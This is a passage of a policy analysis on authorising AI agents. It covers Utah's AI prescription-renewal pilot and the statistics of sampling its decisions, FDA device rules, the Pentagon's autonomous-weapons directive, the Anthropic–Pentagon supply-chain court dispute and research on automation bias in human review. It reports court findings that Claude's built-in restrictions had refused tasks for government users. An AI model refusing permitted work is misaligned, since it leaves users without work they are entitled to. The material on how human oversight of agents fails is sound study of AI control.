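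The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the prescriber should check for side effects and interactions and ask whether the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also wanted people with medical training to review every such proposal before launch.

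The state refused to order a suspension the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggested changes. They saw no need for a suspension while a physician was approving every renewal. They reminded the board that its role is advisory and invited its members to look at the data and future proposals.

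The state's reply is convincing for Phase One, because a patient whose renewal a doctor has read and approved is in much the same position as a patient of an ordinary telehealth service. But the board was mainly worried about renewals that no doctor reads, and the safety of Phase One doesn't address that worry. In its reply, the state describes the later phases, including random checks, but doesn't explain how it will know that the agent is ready for them.

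The board's position is also weak because the board compares the agent with a careful reassessment that many patients never get. Mello (2026) writes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that cost and distance keep many patients from seeing a doctor about a renewal, and that prescribers do much of this work unpaid. She concludes that the pilot should be analyzed rather than dismissed. If patients would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets, an agent could make some mistakes and still leave them better off. To find out whether it would, the state would need to know how often doctors make mistakes on similar renewals and how many patients go without, but the published results cover neither.

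The dispute changed the pilot. In the May memorandum, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and the slides list one drug as removed. The Office also wanted the agent to ask specific questions about bleeding before every refill of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and to call in a physician after any worrying answer. It asked Doctronic to withdraw a clause disclaiming liability for malpractice. Fierce Healthcare reports that the Office and the board now have a joint working group.

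### What 250 reviews can show

Phase One detects common errors well but rare ones poorly. If physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found no harmful errors, the state could be 95% confident only that the true rate of harmful errors was below about 1.2%. This is because, at a true rate of *p*, the chance of finding no harmful errors is (1 − *p*)^250, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. At 1,000 renewals a week, a rate just below that limit would still mean about 12 harmful renewals a week.

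If the agent makes one harmful error in every 1,000 renewals, the chance that none of them turns up among the first 250 is 0.999^250, or about 78%. The later phases add more reviews:

| Reviews without a harmful error | Error rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (Phase One) | Above 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 (Phases One and Two) | Above 0.24% | 29% |
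| 3,000 (sampled in Phase Three) | Above 0.1% | 5% |

A doctor can stop a bad renewal before the patient gets the drug only in Phase One. In Phase Three, a doctor will probably never see it. If 1 in 1,000 renewals is harmful, physicians need to review about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful renewal. If they sample 10%, the agent will have issued 30,000 renewals by then, about 30 of them harmful. At 5%, the lowest rate the agreement allows, it will have issued 60,000, about 60 of them harmful.

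These figures assume that every renewal carries the same risk, errors are independent, the sample is random and the agent doesn't change. They also assume that the physician recognises every harmful error. If reviewers miss half of them, perhaps because they have come to expect the AI to be right, the number of reviews needed doubles to about 6,000. The agreement counts patients, not renewals, and Doctronic says that many patients return for a second or third drug. The state learns less from several renewals for one patient than from the same number for different people, because a gap in one patient's history could affect every one of their renewals.

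The assumption of equal risk is probably the least realistic. The list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would average little more than one renewal per drug. If 2% of requests were for blood thinners, physicians would see about five of them in Phase One, far too few to learn whether the agent asks the right questions about bleeding. The state could make better use of the same physician time by continuing to review every renewal of the riskier drugs and only a small sample of renewals for allergy tablets.

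Other safeguards supplement sampling. Pharmacists can question a renewal, patients can complain to the state, and Doctronic must report any harm it learns of. These safeguards should help most with errors that have quick, obvious effects. For example, a patient whose kidney function is slowly declining may not connect the decline with a renewal six months earlier.

### The federal device route

Software counts as a medical device under US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, as long as they can check the basis of a recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on it. A program that drafts prescription renewals for a doctor to review might qualify, but an agent that issues them itself fits the exemption poorly because no professional checks its decisions. On that reasoning, Doctronic's case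 for exemption would weaken as the pilot moves from Phase One to Phase Three.

The 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR shows what the FDA can ask for. The software checks photographs of a patient's eyes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. An operator in an ordinary clinic takes the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. No similar product was on the market, so the company used the FDA's De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

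The company ran a trial with 900 diabetic patients at ten primary care sites before the FDA let it sell the system. The company committed in advance to minimum scores of 85% for finding the disease and 82.5% for correctly clearing patients without it. An independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes to determine the correct diagnoses. Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software found 173 of them (87%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). Clinics could weigh the miss rate, about one case in eight, when deciding whether to buy the system.

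The version that passed the trial was fixed, but developers want to keep improving their software. In 2022 Congress allowed device makers to submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA, describing the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, but it needs a new review for anything outside the plan. For example, an eye-screening company might plan to retrain its software for a new camera and release the update only if the software still finds at least 85% of cases in a fresh set of images.

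Doctronic's agreement has nothing as strict. The company proposed to update the AI regularly and train it on clinical outcomes, but an update does not restart the count of 250 patients. After the first results, co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might spare patients some delay, but the 91% agreement rate came from the more cautious version and might not hold for a less cautious one. The Office wrote in the data sheet that it was in no hurry to see the AI become less cautious.

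The FDA has not intervened in the pilot so far. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. This is much weaker than an authorisation, because the FDA has not vouched for the agent, Utah cannot waive federal law, and a later administration could take a different view. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let an AI prescribe only if the state permitted it and the FDA had authorised the AI as a device.

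### Evidence before patients rely on the agent

Utah had much less evidence than the FDA before the first patient used the system. Doctronic's proposal relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time and its treatment plan matched 99.2% of the time. The study shows that the AI was capable, but it does not show that the AI could safely handle renewals on its own, because deciding whether someone should stay on the same drug for another three months is a different task from diagnosing a new illness.

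The evidence from Phase One is much more relevant, because the agent does the actual job with real patients while a doctor checks its decisions before they reach the pharmacy. In one respect this is better than the FDA's trial, which took place at a few selected sites and measured accuracy on a single question. Phase One is small, uses the company's own reviewers and has no pass mark, but the state could fix all three weaknesses without giving up the sandbox.

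At five minutes each, 3,000 reviews would take 250 hours, about six weeks of full-time work for one physician. That is a modest amount of work for learning about a 1-in-1,000 error while a doctor can still stop it. Finding enough patients could be harder, since after seven months the pilot was still in a phase planned for 250. Doctronic could speed this up by testing the agent on old renewal requests from clinics that know what happened to the patients afterwards. Old records would not show whether the agent asks good questions in conversation, so these tests could supplement live reviews but not replace them.

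The amount of evidence required should also depend on how much harm an agent could do, much as it does in the OCC's approach to banks. In October, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported three more pilots in the state, including one in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reports that doctors check the first 100 prescriptions from this system, made by Nolla Health, before they go out and the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% a month. Even if doctors find no errors in the first 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. That would be far too high for blood thinners, but it is easier to accept for the system's eight skin treatments, whose side effects, according to the company's chief executive, are limited to local irritation or dryness.

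But the acne pilot also lets an AI choose a patient's treatment, which the state had forbidden Doctronic's agent to do only nine months earlier. Mello has warned about this kind of "scope creep", in which a cautious first approval leads to much wider use than anyone first intended. According to the state's slides, Utah has about 40 more proposals to evaluate.

For the longer term, the slides list several possible approval systems. One resembles a doctor's career, with training that the FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. This would combine the FDA's review of evidence before launch with Utah's supervision in practice. However, the comparison with a doctor is limited because a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight. A licence would therefore have to cover a particular version of the agent, with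 a new test after any change that could affect patients.

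## Authorising autonomous systems for military and intelligence use

Doctronic needed permission from a state office that neither built nor runs its agent, whereas an armed force mostly authorises its own systems. For autonomous weapons in the United States, the main procedure is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), issued by the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The directive replaced a 2012 version and still appeared to be in force in early December 2026. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

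The directive is a policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. By law, the Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It is still autonomous if an operator supervises it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general.

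A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person selects its targets, even if software finds, tracks and ranks the possible targets and determines when to fire. A drone that finds a terror suspect and waits for a soldier's order to fire is therefore semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, as the Kargu-2 drone did in Libya if the UN panel's account is correct.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but the directive has several exemptions:

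| System | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank the operator chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Autonomous, with supervision | No |
| Sentry gun that fires at people while a soldier supervises | Autonomous, with supervision | Yes |
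| Drone that jams enemy radar by itself | Autonomous, but neither lethal nor physically destructive | No |
| Agent that breaks into enemy computers | Outside the directive | No |

The ship's gun is exempt because it defends a crewed vessel against objects that may be too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each shot. The sentry gun has no exemption because its targets are people.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

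The directive's main requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the term as ambiguous as it was in 2012. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase has been central to the US position in UN talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have been very significant.

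The phrase does not require a human in the loop. For example, a commander who sends a drone to attack air-defence radars in one valley for 30 minutes has used judgment about the type of target, the place and the time, even though nobody approves each strike. The directive also requires the drone to finish within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch it off.

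Whether this is enough judgment depends on the circumstances, such as whether civilians live in the valley. It would be difficult to write a fixed rule that covers both the valley and the ship's gun, so some flexibility is sensible. But it would be hard to prove that an official had breached such an open standard.

### Two reviews by senior officials

A weapon without an exemption needs approval from three officials before formal development begins, and again before the military puts it into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third approval must come from the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

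In the first review, the officials verify that the design lets the weapon stay within the commander's limits and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also verify that a test plan and a preliminary legal review exist. By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and lawyers must have finished the legal review.

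A new version of a weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. This is stricter than Doctronic's agreement, under which an update does not restart the count of patients. However, the part of the military that wants the weapon must recognise that the weapon needs review and submit it, and the working group advises on such questions only on request.

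The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

The Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons make named officials answerable for a weapon before it is used. But the Pentagon does not routinely publish which weapons it has reviewed, so the public cannot tell how often officials refuse approval. Congress has more information because it has required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

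### Testing without a pass mark

The testing rules also apply to weapons that are exempt from senior review. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. After a software change, they must check that the change has not weakened any critical safety feature.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the military must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which could be achieved by never firing the weapon.

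Live tests of weapons are expensive, so there may be few of them. Sixty test attacks without an unintended hit would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 5%. Simulations can add thousands of cheap trials, but a real enemy will look for tricks that the simulation's designers did not think of.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, obliges states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974. Its Directive 3000.09 requires such a review whenever the military buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

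Lawyers reviewing a weapon typically ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. The answers for a rifle hardly change from year to year, but for an autonomous weapon the last answer depends on the software and the surroundings. A drone that reliably tells tanks from trucks in a desert might mistake a combine harvester for a tank in farmland. The lawyers therefore need the test results, and their approval applies only to the conditions the tests covered.

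A legal review of a weapon cannot establish that a particular attack is lawful. A commander still has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and no international body checks the result.

### Agents outside the directive

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. It also binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that the US had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

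Software that recommends targets is the hardest to classify. If it is part of a weapon, the directive treats the weapon as semi-autonomous, so it must be tested but does not need senior review. If it is a separate program that lists suspected targets for officers, it is arguably not a weapon system. An officer who approves a name from the list every minute has formally selected each target, but may have added very little judgment.

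Other rules still apply to these systems:

- **Target recommendations** come under the law of war, the rules of engagement for the operation and the military's targeting procedures, which include estimates of civilian harm.
- **Cyber agents** come under the law of war too, and operations need authority from the president or someone to whom the president has delegated it. A federal statute requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 48 hours of using a cyber weapon, and to report the results of legal reviews every quarter.
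- **Intelligence agents** come under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333, which limit what agencies may collect, keep and share about Americans. Both are decades older than software that can read millions of messages and draw conclusions about each sender.
- **Logistics agents** mostly come under ordinary rules for purchasing, testing and cybersecurity.

In 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for all its AI. Under one, staff remain responsible for how they use AI, and under another, they must be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. None of the principles covers who must approve an agent before use.

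A general-purpose model fits poorly into any of these categories, because the same model could both summarise intercepted messages and plan fuel deliveries. The most specific limits on its use may be in the supplier's contract. In 2026 a dispute over two of these limits went to court.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts of the company's dispute with the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, with these restrictions in place, the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

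That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted assurances on the remaining two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use".

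At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the company's designation as a supply chain risk and told military contractors to end all business with it. Formal letters followed in early March. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), it was the first such designation of an American company.

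### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. It also found that the designation did not meet the terms of the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.

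The court based much of its ruling on how Claude works in practice. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and the Pentagon runs its own tests before using each new one. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo justifying it emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers, but not that it may impose these penalties.

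On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority rejected the free speech claim because the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

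The courts differed partly because of how the laws are worded, since a domestic supplier is easier to call "any person" than an "adversary". They also saw the facts differently. The California court found that Claude's refusals at a federal health agency involved the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. It traced the dispute over a military operation to one executive's comment to another supplier, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

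Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had already called the designation "spectacular" overreach at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words suggest it had different threats in mind.

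On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the second law.

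### Who should decide what a military agent may do

The government's best argument is that elected leaders should control the lawful use of force, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The military also has to know in advance that its tools will work. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in one meeting that officers could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which would work poorly during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who supported the government in the appeal, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business" but objects to letting a supplier that the military depends on keep control over lawful uses.

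Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, especially when it knows better than the buyer how the product fails. Restricting AI to "lawful" uses is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the Pentagon could rewrite Directive 3000.09 at short notice, and a use of AI in surveillance may be lawful only because Congress has not yet considered it.

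The two positions are partly compatible. The Pentagon can keep control of its operations by buying from a company that accepts its terms, and Hegseth told Anthropic that there were many such companies. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because contractors may have built Claude into systems they sell to the military. The government could specify which models those systems may use, but the designation went much further at first, when Hegseth told contractors to drop Anthropic even for unrelated work.

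The contract was a weaker safeguard than either side's rhetoric suggested. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. If an officer had used the model for mass surveillance, the company would probably have learned of it only from the Pentagon or the press. A limit passed by Congress would be better because elected representatives would have chosen it, and inspectors with access to classified records could check whether the military obeyed.

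### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also reorganising the people who will use these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes as the military's 12th combatant command. Combatant commands run operations in a region or of a particular kind. Each armed service will also set up its own component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). An internal memo issued on 30 November sets near-term deadlines for establishing the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

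Under the 2023 directive, combatant commanders use autonomous weapons but do not approve them. They need specific permission to go beyond the conditions that the senior officials approved. The new command will therefore be unable to approve its own weapons unless the Pentagon amends the directive.

The commander of Special Operations Command can already develop weapons and submit them for review, as the head of an armed service can. If the Pentagon gave the new command the same powers, one organisation could request, build and use a weapon, which would make the senior reviews a more important check.

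In July this year, Hegseth created a new post to manage unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). A memo in November aimed to speed up the Pentagon's approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Even without this change, many such weapons would be exempt from senior review if they defended a base or vehicle under human supervision.

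If the new command asks for many more attack drones, however, the same few officials will have to review them all, and commanders tired of waiting may ask for the urgent-need waiver. Congress could check for this by asking each year how many weapons the officials approved, how many they refused, and how many went ahead under a waiver.

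## Making human review catch errors

Banks, medical regulators and armed forces all rely at some point on a person to check an agent's work, such as a supervisor who approves a wire transfer, a physician who reads a prescription renewal or an officer who confirms a target. Review is a safeguard if it makes wrong decisions much less likely to take effect. A reviewer who approves nearly everything adds very little safety, although the organisation then has a signed approval and somebody to blame.

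The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The EU's AI Act mentions this bias by name, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal effects of doing so. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

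### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to examine the evidence as well as the agent's conclusion. A physician can check a prescription renewal against the patient's other medicines in five minutes, but can only read the agent's summary in ten seconds. The reviewer also has to be competent at the task, because someone who couldn't have made the decision alone has little basis for rejecting the agent's.

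Reviewers also need information that the agent didn't supply. Doctronic's physicians had only what its agent had gathered. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's background did. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that loan officers at a small-business lender added more profit to the AI's recommendations when decisions drew on information that is hard to reduce to numbers, such as an impression of the owner.

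Finally, the reviewer must be able to stop the decision without being penalised for it. A bank that pays reviewers by the number of payments they clear gives them a reason not to look for errors. Incentives can even change what people want to know. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted defaults. When they learned from explanations that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, they were more likely to override it, but those whose bonuses depended on repayment tended to avoid the explanations.

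### How reviewers respond to wrong advice

The clearest recent medical evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

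Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect the other three cases, the difference on the flawed cases was about twice as large. About 70% of participants consulted the model at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the training and the freedom to ignore the advice did not protect them. But the trial was small and used written cases, so physicians could not question or examine a patient.

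Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but wrong suggestions still mislead experienced reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

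In a national security study, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people in nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They could then change their answer after receiving advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the other group. Counting only rounds where the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

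This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that military training was the reason. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds against 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but the number of rounds in the analysis suggests that this includes people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier analysis of the full public survey of 9,000 people, found that automation bias was highest among people with a little knowledge of AI, so a short introductory course might do more harm than good.

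Reviewers can also bring their own biases. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for simulated loans or jobs. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, but participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Participants without AI favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. In follow-up interviews, participants were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

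The advice in these experiments was wrong in 30% to 50% of cases. An agent worth using will make mistakes far less often, which probably makes review harder. In Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, reviewers gain less from paying attention as the AI improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

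### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers may lose their skills after working routinely with AI. At the end of 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI that helps doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided colonoscopies afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*.

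The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Exposure to AI still predicted lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each period lasted only about three months, so the study cannot show whether the loss would grow or whether doctors would recover with practice. These doctors still performed every procedure themselves. A physician who spends each day approving an agent's renewals gets even less practice at deciding, but would have to take over if the agent failed.

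### Whether explanations help

Many organisations hope that an agent's reasons will help reviewers spot its mistakes. This can work when the reasons are easy to check against the case. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The experiment varied the amount of information and whether the algorithm's reasons were included. Together, people and the algorithm made better decisions than either did alone. Reviewers were best at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm if its reasons contradicted each other.

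According to Lu in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), reviewers who saw the reasons did not disagree much more often, but their overrides were more selective. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. But when reviewers disagreed too much, their decisions got worse.

In other cases, explanations make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors used an AI assistant that cited medical literature. Over 736 decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The assistant led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. When the doctor was right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the assistant,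 but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomise which answers had convincing citations, so the two groups of cases may have differed in difficulty.

More detail about an algorithm can also give people false confidence. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reports an experiment in which 8,860 UK adults were asked to accept or challenge an algorithm's credit decisions. Participants who learned more about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident but judged its decisions less well on average. A list of all the data available to the algorithm helped people notice when it had ignored something relevant, but made them worse at spotting incorrect data. The participants were ordinary consumers, and professional loan officers might do better.

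One likely reason for the mixed results is that explanations take effort to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* notes that in experiments with hard tasks, the explanations were often as complicated as the tasks themselves. A reviewer in a hurry will accept such an explanation without checking it. Showing the reviewer the bank balance, laboratory result or image that could prove the agent wrong would help more than adding another paragraph of reasoning.

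Another approach is to tell reviewers where to look hardest. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues, and a green light could be dangerous if all the models miss the same error.

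### What review costs in staff

If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and 0.5% are wrong, it makes 50 errors a day. At one minute per decision, reviewing them all would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Covering seven days a week would take about 30 full-time reviewers, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If they caught 70% of the errors, 15 would still get through each day.

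Reviewing a random 10% sample takes about two shifts, but the sample contains only about five errors, and a reviewer with the same catch rate finds three or four of them. This helps estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, but it leaves more than 90% of the errors in place.

The same two shifts achieve much more if review concentrates on risky cases. Suppose that new payees, unusual amounts or conflicting records pick out a tenth of the decisions, and that this tenth contains 60% of the errors:

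| Plan | Decisions reviewed | Staff time a day | Errors met | Errors caught at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 10,000 | 167 hours | 50 | 35 |
| Random tenth | 1,000 | 17 hours | 5 | 3 or 4 |
| Riskiest tenth | 1,000 | 17 hours | 30 | 21 |
| Riskiest tenth, plus 200 others at random | 1,200 | 20 hours | 30 or 31 | 21 or 22 |

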